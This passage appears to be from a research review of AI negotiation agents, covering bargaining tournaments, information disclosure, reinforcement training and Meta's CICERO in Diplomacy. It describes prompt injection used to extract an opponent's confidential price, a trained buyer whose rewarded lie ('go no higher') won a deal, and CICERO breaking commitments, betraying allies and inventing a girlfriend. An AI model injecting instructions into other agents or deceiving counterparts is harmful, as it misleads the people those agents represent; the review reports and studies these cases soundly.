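These differences were smaller than the effect of changing a few numbers in the prompt. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting another round. In self-play, buyers took 70.9% when the seller was much less patient and 40.2% when the buyer was much less patient. Ideal bargainers would have given the patient buyer about 91% and the impatient one about 13%. The models' splits favored the side with the stronger position but stayed closer to even than the ideal ones.

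A firm can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, however much delay would harm the firm. Liang and Xu treat this as a way to get better terms. In their game, though, the other agent also received the patience level and had no reason to doubt it. A real supplier would have to guess how patient the firm was, and might not believe an agent that claimed it could wait indefinitely.

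### Warmth, dominance and prompt injection

The largest tournament, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), compared prompts that 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote for AI negotiators. The researchers modelled it on Robert Axelrod's contests of the 1980s, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the "nice" ones did best. Entrants could practise on the sale of a lamp and a rental contract. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three negotiations, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round.

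The researchers had GPT-4.5 read each prompt and score it from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant assertiveness and firmness in pursuing one's own needs. A prompt could score high on both. As a check, one researcher independently rated some of the prompts. The researchers then estimated how each result varied with one score, with the other held constant.

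Across all the negotiations, agents with warmer prompts won more for themselves, created more joint surplus and left their counterparts more satisfied. Among completed deals only, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and employment talks, and the joint surplus was no larger. Dominant agents took more from each deal but reached fewer deals.

Suppose a dominant agent wins 60 points whenever it gets a deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations, while a warm agent wins 50 points per deal and closes 90%. The dominant agent averages 36 points and the warm one 45. Warmth seems to have raised the joint surplus in a similar way, by preventing impasses rather than by finding better trades. The advantage therefore depends on the opponents. If they always gave in eventually, the dominant agent would close every deal and outscore the warm one.

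The transcripts fit this explanation. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were associated with impasse. Warmth may not fully explain the results, since people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways, and the analysis included only the two scores.

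These results can be reconciled with the Yale tournament, where the accommodating Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer, because an agent can thank its opponent and ask about its needs without cutting its price. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave money away quickly, and o3's high opening prices worked because it was willing to lower them. In both tournaments, failing to reach a deal hurt agents' results badly.

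Some tactics in the MIT competition have no human equivalent. Vaccaro and colleagues list three that affected the results: having the agent reason in steps before it replies, telling it to conceal its strategy, and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an agent sends a message that the other model mistakes for an instruction. For example, an agent might pretend to be the organiser and ask its opponent to summarise its confidential orders.

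Prompt injection can work because a language model receives its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text in the same conversation, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which to obey. The instructions usually include the reservation price. An agent that extracts this figure can demand almost the whole surplus, so it may beat an opponent that is better at bargaining. A human negotiator would probably dismiss a message that tried this. Winning this way depends more on a security flaw than on bargaining skill, and the advantage should shrink as developers train models to resist such messages.

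### How much a late agreement is worth

The supply-chain study provides the clearest evidence on joint surplus because it calculates what ideal bargainers would achieve. Liang and Xu compared each contract with the most profitable one for that level of demand and found that the AI agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus. When they also deducted a penalty for delay, the figure fell to 66.2%, while ideal bargainers would have captured 96.4%.

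To account for delay, they gave each side a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a gain loses 10% of its value each round, so a $100 gain is worth $90 in the second round and $81 in the third. When both sides had this factor, the agents took 3.39 rounds on average, which is 2.39 rounds of delay. That delay reduces a gain to about 78% of its value (0.9 to the power of 2.39). The contracts captured 95.2% of the surplus before discounting, so about 74% should remain. The reported figure is 74.7%, slightly different because it averages over individual negotiations. In the other three settings, one side had a factor of 0.7 or 0.4. At 0.4, a $100 gain is worth only $16 in the third round. Across all four settings, an average of 66.2% of the surplus remained after discounting.

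Ideal bargainers lose little value because they rarely wait. They agree in the first round unless the seller opens and the buyer has weak demand. In that case, which arises one time in four, the buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. With discount factors of 0.9, this delay reduces the deal's value by 10%, so bargainers keep 97.5% on average. Including the harsher settings lowers the overall average to 96.4%.

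| Negotiators | Average rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Older models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Ideal bargainers | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

More capable models found better contracts but took more rounds to reach them. When scores are penalized for delay, the flagship models lose their lead. The highest score after the penalty, 79.3%, came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the study classes as an older model, while the flagship Qwen3-Max scored only 50.8%.

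Whether capability increases the joint surplus therefore depends on whether delay actually reduces the value of a deal. Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test, and two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds. For a firm whose agents settle a contract in a minute, the undiscounted 95.4% is more useful. The discounted figure would matter if a manager had to approve each offer or if prices were changing during the negotiation.

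The last column is better evidence that capability helps. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but some of those contracts lost money for one side, although both agents had instructions to refuse such terms. GPT-4o-mini was involved in the most, at 36.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. These were the only two models in the study that did not reason before answering. Most of the mistakes came from buyers overestimating what they would earn from sales. A high agreement rate can therefore hide bad deals, and models with better arithmetic sign far fewer of them.

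### When agents know too much

The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit arises from private information, so agents that know everything about each other should miss fewer deals. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with ten models, including some of the newest. In most tests, copies of the same model played every role.

One test was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each with a single item to buy or sell. All six submitted a price at the same time and could not revise it. A program then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded halfway between the two.

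In one version, agents knew their own value and how the buyers and sellers ranked, but not the others' exact values. Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains in this version and 64.1% when every agent could see all the exact values. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1's from 98.9% to 91.0%.

The extra information encouraged both sides to ask for too much. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and a seller would accept $30. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask $45 and the buyer might offer $70, so they trade at $57.50. If each can see the other's figure, the seller might think it safe to ask $80, and the buyer might think it safe to offer $40. Either price would have worked against a less demanding opponent, but together they prevent a trade and lose the whole $60 gain. The pair could avoid this by both writing $60, but any other price between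 $30 and $90 would also work if both wrote it, and they cannot tell from the exact values which one to choose.

The recorded prices follow this pattern. With full information, sellers asked for higher markups in all ten models, and buyers offered less in nine. The program still paired buyers and sellers well. If every pair it formed had traded, they could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Full information did the most damage where the two sides had the most to gain, because that left the most room for greedy prices. When margins were narrow, it led to more trades for several models.

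Greater capability did not prevent losses with full information. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 captured 92.0% under that condition, far more than Claude Opus 5.5. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the ten models with each other, and all six combinations did 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points worse with full information. They ran only 30 auction markets, chosen to cover particular trading conditions rather than the full range of real ones, so the losses may be larger or smaller in other markets.

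Information had more varied effects when agents could talk. In a second test, two agents traded two kinds of goods. Knowing the other side's exact values, rather than only which goods it preferred, reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, it gained 11.1 percentage points and the first agent lost 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% because the exact values helped it find good trades it had been missing.

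Information also helped more when the problems were harder. With ten kinds of goods, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. Agents use the same facts to find trades and to press each other for better terms, so full disclosure helps most when good trades are hard to find. A mediator can use the facts only to find trades. In markets where agents negotiating directly had done better with less information than with exact values, the researchers gave the exact values to an AI mediator and told it to maximise the total gain. It came close to the best possible result, though both agents still had to accept its proposal.

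### Bargaining with people instead

None of these tournaments includes people, so they cannot show whether the agents bargain better than humans. The supply-chain agents' 95.4% would be unimpressive if experienced buyers and sellers reached 98%. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually agreed with little delay, which is slight evidence that people might be faster than the agents.

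Tactics that beat a model may fail against a person. In the shortest negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues ran, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When both agents knew the exact values, GPT-5.1 sellers that went first took an average of 97.3% of the gain in the deals they made with GPT-5.1 buyers. Many people would refuse such an offer even if refusing cost them money.

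Models may also share habits, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. All nine supply-chain models drifted towards an even split when one side had a much stronger position. If every agent in a tournament has this habit, the tournament can't show what happens when an opponent exploits it. AI agents also provided the satisfaction ratings in the MIT competition. In a separate check, similar AI ratings correlated with people's at 0.576, so a tournament winner might not leave human counterparts as satisfied as AI ones.

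As in the business-school cases, the agents in these tournaments were told their goals. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees and had to learn what each person liked to read from a five-minute chat. Given two of the books, an agent correctly predicted which one its person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short of its potential, mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

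## Why models that reason well can still bargain badly

The book-trading agents in Project Swap fell short mostly because they knew too little about what their own principals wanted. But an agent can bargain badly even when it knows what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The agents understood the list but gained little or no advantage from it.

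### A car sale with the buyer's wishes in view

In this test, a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent has private weights that set how much each term matters to its score. A program converts the terms to numbers between 0 and 1, so a price of $35,000 becomes 0.6 for a buyer whose range is $20,000 to $45,000. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the total so that the worst permitted contract scores 0 and the agent's ideal contract scores 1. Because the weights are random, the two sides often have different priorities, which leaves room for trades like the one between salary and remote work.

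The researchers gave the ranked list to neither agent, one agent or both. The list sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible, and came with advice, such as never to concede something the other side values without getting something in return. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both roles in 100 negotiations under each condition.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
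|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who had the list scored lower than sellers who didn't, and their buyers scored higher, even though a shrewd seller could have used the list to offer the buyer just enough to accept and keep the rest. The seller's loss of 0.044 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors. These scores cover only completed deals, and sellers with the list also completed fewer. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's hardly changes.

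When both sides had a list, their combined score in completed deals rose from 1.096 to 1.148. In a second experiment, informed agents came closer to Pareto-efficient deals. The agents therefore used some of the information to create value, but the sellers claimed none of that value.

Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the agents had overlooked the list. They had another language model read each agent's written reasoning and note what the agent believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction right. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct. Before anyone had made an offer, one of these buyers wrote that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and an annual service plan, which were the three features with the largest weights for the seller. This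 only required repeating a list from the prompt, but it shows that the problem arose after the agents had taken in the list.

### Concessions with nothing in return

To find where the agents went wrong, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and measured two things. The first is the agent's concession to the other side, *c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ), where Δ is the change in a term on the 0-to-1 scale, and *d* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if less. The sum covers every term whose importance to the other side the agent mentions in its reasoning. The second is the agent's own gain, *g*, which is the average change in the terms that matter most to it, counted as positive when they move the way it wants.

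Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date, and writes that the buyer wants a bigger trade-in allowance. The seller's price range spans $30,000, so a change of $3,000 counts as 0.1. The allowance range spans $10,000, so $2,000 counts as 0.2.

| The seller's next offer | Concession *c* | Own gain *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance up $2,000 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Allowance up $2,000, price up $3,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
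| Allowance up $2,000, price down $3,000 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

Only the middle offer is a trade. When Qwen3-235B made concessions, its own gain was usually near zero or negative, and that gain was lowest for whichever side was the only one with the list. Sellers were also more willing than buyers to move toward what they thought the other side wanted.

These measures are somewhat harsh. They miss a concession that the other side reciprocates two turns later, and conceding on price always lowers *g* if price is one of the agent's own priorities. But the final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000 on average.

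Obedience may explain part of this, since the prompts told both agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. It can't explain why sellers gave away more than buyers, because both had the same instructions. The researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer again gained when only the seller had the list (by 0.070), while the seller's score fell by an amount well within chance. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were more generous than Qwen's, so only the seller's weakness appeared in both models.

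Newer models have overtaken both of these, and at least one, GPT-6 Sol, has a different problem. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading test, it used such information to press for its own gain at the expense of the total gain. The best models may therefore already be getting better at exploiting information, though nobody has tested them on the car sale with the same lists.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to make the agents trade concessions. Before each offer, an agent had to name something to concede, name something to demand in return, and combine them into a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to being Pareto-efficient. In one exchange, both agents proposed sensible packages, but neither built on the other's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return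 for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller had planned to include the accessories and demand that the allowance go back to $5,000, so it proposed that instead of taking up the buyer's trade.

In the 2024 paper *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson and colleagues found that models of the time struggled most with cooperative bargaining, in which both sides can gain. Bergemann and colleagues note that the models in that study also often accepted inferior offers and lost track of their goals.

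### The pull of the first price

If agents don't bargain from their own priorities, the opening offer can determine the terms instead, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 123 of the car negotiations that involved a sedan, the final price followed the first price anyone named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger models are less prone to anchoring, the pull of an opening price on the final one. They ran 100 simulated sales with each of two models, with the same model playing buyer and seller. The seller's minimum price was drawn from between 20 and 40, and the buyer's maximum from between 60 and 80. They then measured where the opening and final prices fell between those two limits, a range known as the zone of possible agreement. The rank correlation between opening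 and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the sales by opening position gave exactly the same order as ranking them by final position.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 45, limits of 20 and 60 would put those prices 75% and 63% of the way up the zone, while limits of 40 and 80 would put them 25% and 13% of the way up. The two positions would rise and fall together, even though the opening price never changed and so couldn't have influenced anything. The models came close to this, since Ríos and colleagues found that opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5 across a wide range of seller's limits.

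Changing the opening price is a better test. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compared camera sales in which the seller first asked $550 with sales in which the seller first asked $520. With the lower opening price, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $12.50 less on average, Gemini 1.0 Pro $14.80 less and Gemini 1.5 Flash $5.40 less. The final prices therefore differed by between about a fifth and a half of the $30 difference in opening prices. The opening price did affect what these models paid, but they are much older than the ones Ríos and colleagues tested.

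People are also prone to anchoring, so it doesn't put AI agents at an obvious disadvantage. An agent can even profit from it, as o3 apparently did in the Yale tournament by opening at three times its lowest acceptable price. The more troubling result in *The Illusion of Rationality* is that general ability was a poor predictor of bargaining results. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, score similarly on general benchmarks, but the smaller one did much worse in a sale with limits of 40 and 60. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of the six models but a poor buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles.

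### Giving the buyer a formula

Oh and colleagues tried to improve bargaining by telling the buyer how to value a deal. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine kinds of market, including monopolies, sales by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. They score the buyer with a formula called MERIT, which adds three parts with roughly equal weights:

- the share of the possible saving that the buyer keeps, (*limit* − *price*) / (*limit* − *cost*)
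- how far the buyer moved the seller, (*opening* − *price*) / (*opening* − *cost*)
- how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted, from 0 to 1

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera that costs the seller $400. The seller opens at $550, and they agree on $450. The buyer gets half of the possible saving and has moved the seller two-thirds of the way from the opening price to cost. If it is the right camera, the weighted total, called MERIT, is about 2.2 out of 3. The researchers chose the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. MERIT predicted their choices with an accuracy score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone and 0.5 for guessing.

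The method puts this formula in the buyer's prompt. The buyer guesses the seller's cost from how quickly the price is falling and calculates how different deals would score before making an offer. Given the formula, Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned that a seller's cost was probably near $400 and calculated what a deal at $450 would be worth. When simply told to think before acting, the same model planned to push a little further and feign disinterest.

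In sales of a single product, the formula raised the average score of five older models from 1.160 to 1.576. Six newer models, facing a different seller, improved from 1.582 to 1.747. Even when GPT-5.1 was already reasoning at length, the formula raised its score from 1.999 to 2.127. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the buyer learns from the formula how the researchers will grade it. But when several products were on offer, the newer models also reached a deal 96.1% of the time with the formula, compared with 92.0% without it, and the researchers report that prices and profits improved in line with the scores.

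These gains, like those from the planning prompts in *PieArena*, suggest that models have some bargaining ability they don't use unprompted. A formula may work better than the give-and-ask template because it lets the agent compare whole deals, while the template only sets the form of the next offer. But the formula measures only the buyer's benefit, so a high score can come entirely at the seller's expense.

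### Training on the result

The other approach is to change the model itself. Bergemann and colleagues did this with their two small Qwen3 models, which have 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They then attempted each case eight times against GPT-4.1, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. Each attempt could score up to 1.5 points for valid and consistent moves, and up to 1 more for the share of the surplus the model won.

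Imitation training made the 14-billion-parameter model much more selective as a seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Practice then raised the deal rate to 99.0%, but the model's share of each deal ended at 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it started with.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the model's worse bargaining after practice to the scoring. If a seller needs at least $100 and the buyer will pay only $90, the seller should refuse, because selling at $90 would lose $10. But both choices earned zero for surplus, so the model had no reason to learn the difference. When the 8-billion-parameter model was selling to GPT-4.1 and no worthwhile deal existed, it originally accepted a bad one 4.0% of the time. Imitation reduced this to 0.5%, and practice raised it back to 4.0%. The scoring may not be the whole explanation, though. If it had pushed the model to close more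 deals, the model should have closed more as a buyer too. Instead, it closed 69.8% both before and after practice, while its share of the surplus fell from 40.8% to 20.4%.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a scoring rule without this flaw. The buyer's score for a deal is its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Walking away scores zero, a deal when the cost exceeds the budget scores less than zero, and any offer above the budget ends the talks with a score of −1. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy from an untrained copy of itself, using 802 products from Amazon.

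In the first dozen rounds of training, the buyer learned to open very low. Over the next eight, sellers kept refusing and talks ended in deadlock. The buyer then raised its opening offers until the deal rate recovered. From round 30 it lowered them again, but now it negotiated for longer and still closed about 90% of deals. One test item had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56. The trained model opened at $10, then moved to $25 and $30. It got the item for $30 after saying it could "go no higher", a lie that its training had rewarded.

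| Buyer | Average score | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 0.354 | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% |

Training helped far more here than reasoning did. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training, the trained buyer claimed more value than a GPT-5.4 buyer did, scoring 0.408 compared with 0.182. But it closed only 75.0% of those deals, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4%. Price was the only issue, so every missed deal reduced the joint surplus, and the two sides together got less with the trained buyer.

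In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) study negotiations closer to the car sale. They trained Google's Gemma 4 models to act as the seller in contract negotiations covering seven to ten issues, without telling them how much the buyer valued each issue. The score is the seller's own result from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if the talks fail. In one set of training runs, the 12-billion-parameter model improved from 0.525 to 0.601 against two buyers it hadn't trained with. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, playing the same seller, scored 0.515 and 0.504.

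The trained 12-billion-parameter seller often named most of the contract's terms in its opening message, and the largest model, with 31 billion parameters, did so almost every time. The untrained models rarely named any. This fits the tendency of first offers to draw the final deal toward them, although Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the openings caused the better results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also found that trained small models became more selective about what they conceded.

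Some of this skill may not carry over to conditions unlike those in training. Tabacof and Joglekar kept a used-car sale out of training to use as a test, and only two of eight improvements on it were distinguishable from zero, though the test was small. Their smallest model, trained with much larger adjustments at each step, improved mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is related to the two GPT models it had practised with.

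### Fixed formats in place of free talk

An easier fix is to restrict how the models make offers, without changing the models themselves. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of its favourite good, they get 400 points between them. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

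The agents first negotiated in ordinary conversation. In a second, structured version, every message had to be a formal offer, an acceptance or an exit, and each offer had to state the proposed split in numbers. A third version added a program that checked each message and returned it to the sender if it broke a rule.

| Model | Free talk | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
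| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

These figures are shares of the maximum in completed deals. The smaller model never did much better than an even split. A checking program can catch an impossible division or an offer made out of turn, but it doesn't stop two agents from splitting everything evenly.

Every negotiation in the fixed formats ended in agreement, while free talk appeared to fail in up to 10% of cases. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreement but the software had recorded them as failures. With only 30 negotiations per version and two small models, these results are weak evidence for structured protocols. In a third experiment, three agents tried to divide five tasks. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, and the experiment never reached the intended comparison.

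### A lasting limit or a gap in training

The failure of forced trades is the best evidence that the weakness might last. The agents had the relevant facts and explicit instructions to ask for something in return, but they still didn't build on each other's offers. GPT-5.4's small improvement from extra reasoning also suggests the weakness might last, as does Shah and colleagues' claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models don't bargain better. These are roughly the results we would expect if bargaining required a kind of planning that language models lack.

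But the training experiments are evidence against a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues' model went from almost nothing to 0.766 in about 60 rounds of training, with no increase in size. Bergemann and colleagues' Qwen3 models won larger shares after imitating DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, then lost those gains after practising against GPT-4.1. These results fit the argument that developers have mostly trained models to please the person they are talking to, and seldom to get good terms from that person. A written formula also produced large gains without changing the model. The car-sale results therefore describe two models with a particular training history, and the same models might do much better after practising negotiations.

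So far this case is much stronger for claiming value than for creating it. Liu and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues trained models to haggle over a single price, and Tabacof and Joglekar rewarded the seller only for its own result. *PieArena* offers better evidence on creating value. GPT-5 playing against itself found more of the available trades than pairs of students did, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to trade across issues, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 would gain from knowing a stranger's priorities.

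Repeating the car sale with a trained seller would separate the two explanations better than any of these results. If the seller scored higher when given the buyer's list and still closed about as many deals, the original failure was probably a matter of training. The buyers should include people, because every trained agent here learned from and negotiated against other language models. A model may keep negotiating after an offer of $10 for a $70 product, but many human sellers would not reply.

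## Alliances, promises and shared resources among many parties

With three or more parties, coalitions can keep forming and breaking up, as in the example of the three states dividing 15 points. In larger groups, each party can also benefit from an agreement without doing its share.

Suppose five friends split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 5 points more than a cheap one to the person eating it, but adds 6 points to the bill. Whoever orders it pays only a fifth of the extra cost, 1.2 points, and so gains 3.8 points whatever the others order. Yet each friend gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The friends can promise to order cheaply, but they have to trust each other unless they are programs that can read each other's code. Punishing a cheat is also harder than between two people, because a friend who retaliates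 by ordering an expensive meal next time also raises the bill for the three who kept their promise.

### How CICERO played Diplomacy

The best-known test of these problems is Diplomacy, a board game about Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once.

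Diplomacy has no dice. Every unit has a strength of 1, and each unit that supports it adds 1, so one army can't dislodge another without support. That support can come from another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about getting it. The rules don't enforce promises. A player who has promised support can attack instead, and the victim finds out only when everyone sees the orders.

In 2022, Meta built CICERO, the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a system with two main parts. A planning program chose the moves, and a language model turned the plans into messages. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Meta trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games.

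CICERO began by predicting what everyone else would do. One model, trained to imitate human players, read the board and the conversation and estimated how likely each move was. The planner then adjusted these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player making them. In simplified form, it made the probability of a move *a* proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

where *τ* is the imitation model's estimate, *Q* is the move's value to that player, and *λ* sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. Suppose an ally has promised not to attack, the imitation model gives an attack a 20% chance, and attacking would be worth 1 point more to the ally than keeping the promise. With *λ* at 1, the chance of an attack rises to 40%. With *λ* at 10, it is only 22%. CICERO had no separate lie detector. It gave a promise some weight, and less weight when breaking it would pay.

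The planner next chose CICERO's best move. For each player CICERO was talking to, the planner also picked whichever of that player's plausible moves would help CICERO most. The language model then wrote a message to fit the two moves, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. CICERO repeated the whole calculation every time it sent or received a message.

Finally, several filters checked each message. A group of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that didn't match the plan. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and blocked messages that would hurt CICERO, for example by warning someone of an attack.

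CICERO learned how much positions were worth by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The penalty was necessary because an earlier program that had learned only from self-play did badly with people, even in a version of Diplomacy without talking. That program had learned a strategy that worked with copies of itself but didn't make sense to human allies.

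Meta entered CICERO in 40 games in an online league, where its 82 opponents did not know they were playing an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. CICERO finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five. Each turn allowed only five minutes of negotiation, so opponents had little time to notice odd messages or make elaborate plans.

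### Tactics and persuasion

An AI may score highly in Diplomacy because it moves its units well rather than because it negotiates well. Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version that forbids all communication. Players have to guess each other's intentions from their moves, but they can still form alliances. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one player recalls Diplodocus moving into an Austrian home centre early in a game, which most players would treat as an act of war. Diplodocus finished that game in a very strong position, and the player credits it with raising the standard of Gunboat play.

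Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate CICERO's tactical skill from its communication skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they report 24 games, each played by two to four people and several copies of CICERO. CICERO won 20 of them. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

The researchers asked people to enter their intended moves before each round of talks. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, while CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time. But these players knew that some opponents were AIs and became good at spotting them, so some of the difference may come from distrust of machines rather than weaker arguments.

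Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three copies could communicate and four could not. Some of the communicating copies could use language freely, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies with the best of these arrangements did better than those sending random messages by about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance. Copies playing France, the strongest country, did better than those playing Russia by 2.8 centres. This suggests that CICERO won mostly through tactics, although copies of CICERO may respond less to persuasion than people do.

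### Did CICERO deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, Meta also said that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. The survey disputes this with examples from CICERO's games. In one, CICERO played France and made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never meant to keep. CICERO also abandoned alliances once they stopped helping it win, and led a human player to believe that it had a girlfriend.

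CICERO could betray people even when its messages honestly reflected the move it planned at the time, because it made a new plan after every message and nothing required it to tell an ally that the old one had changed. When it chose its orders, it gave very little weight to consistency with what it had said. Its messages about later turns were even less closely tied to its plans, because the moves they described came from the model that imitated humans, not from the planner. The filter that compared messages with planned moves also did not cover claims about other things, such as a girlfriend.

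Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to look for broken commitments in CICERO's messages. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages really were broken commitments, and the software could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had named a specific move. The count is reasonable evidence that CICERO kept its word about individual moves at least as well as people did, but it doesn't support the claim that CICERO never betrayed an ally.

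People still trusted CICERO less. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to it more. By their own account, they lied in about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO (273 of about 5,150), compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276). Keeping promises helps a negotiator only if the others notice, and these players were bad at judging honesty. They correctly identified just five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

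### Language models at the same board

CICERO could play only Diplomacy, and it needed a separate planner to choose its moves. General-purpose models can now play the game from a written description of the board. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (June 2025) reported that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray.

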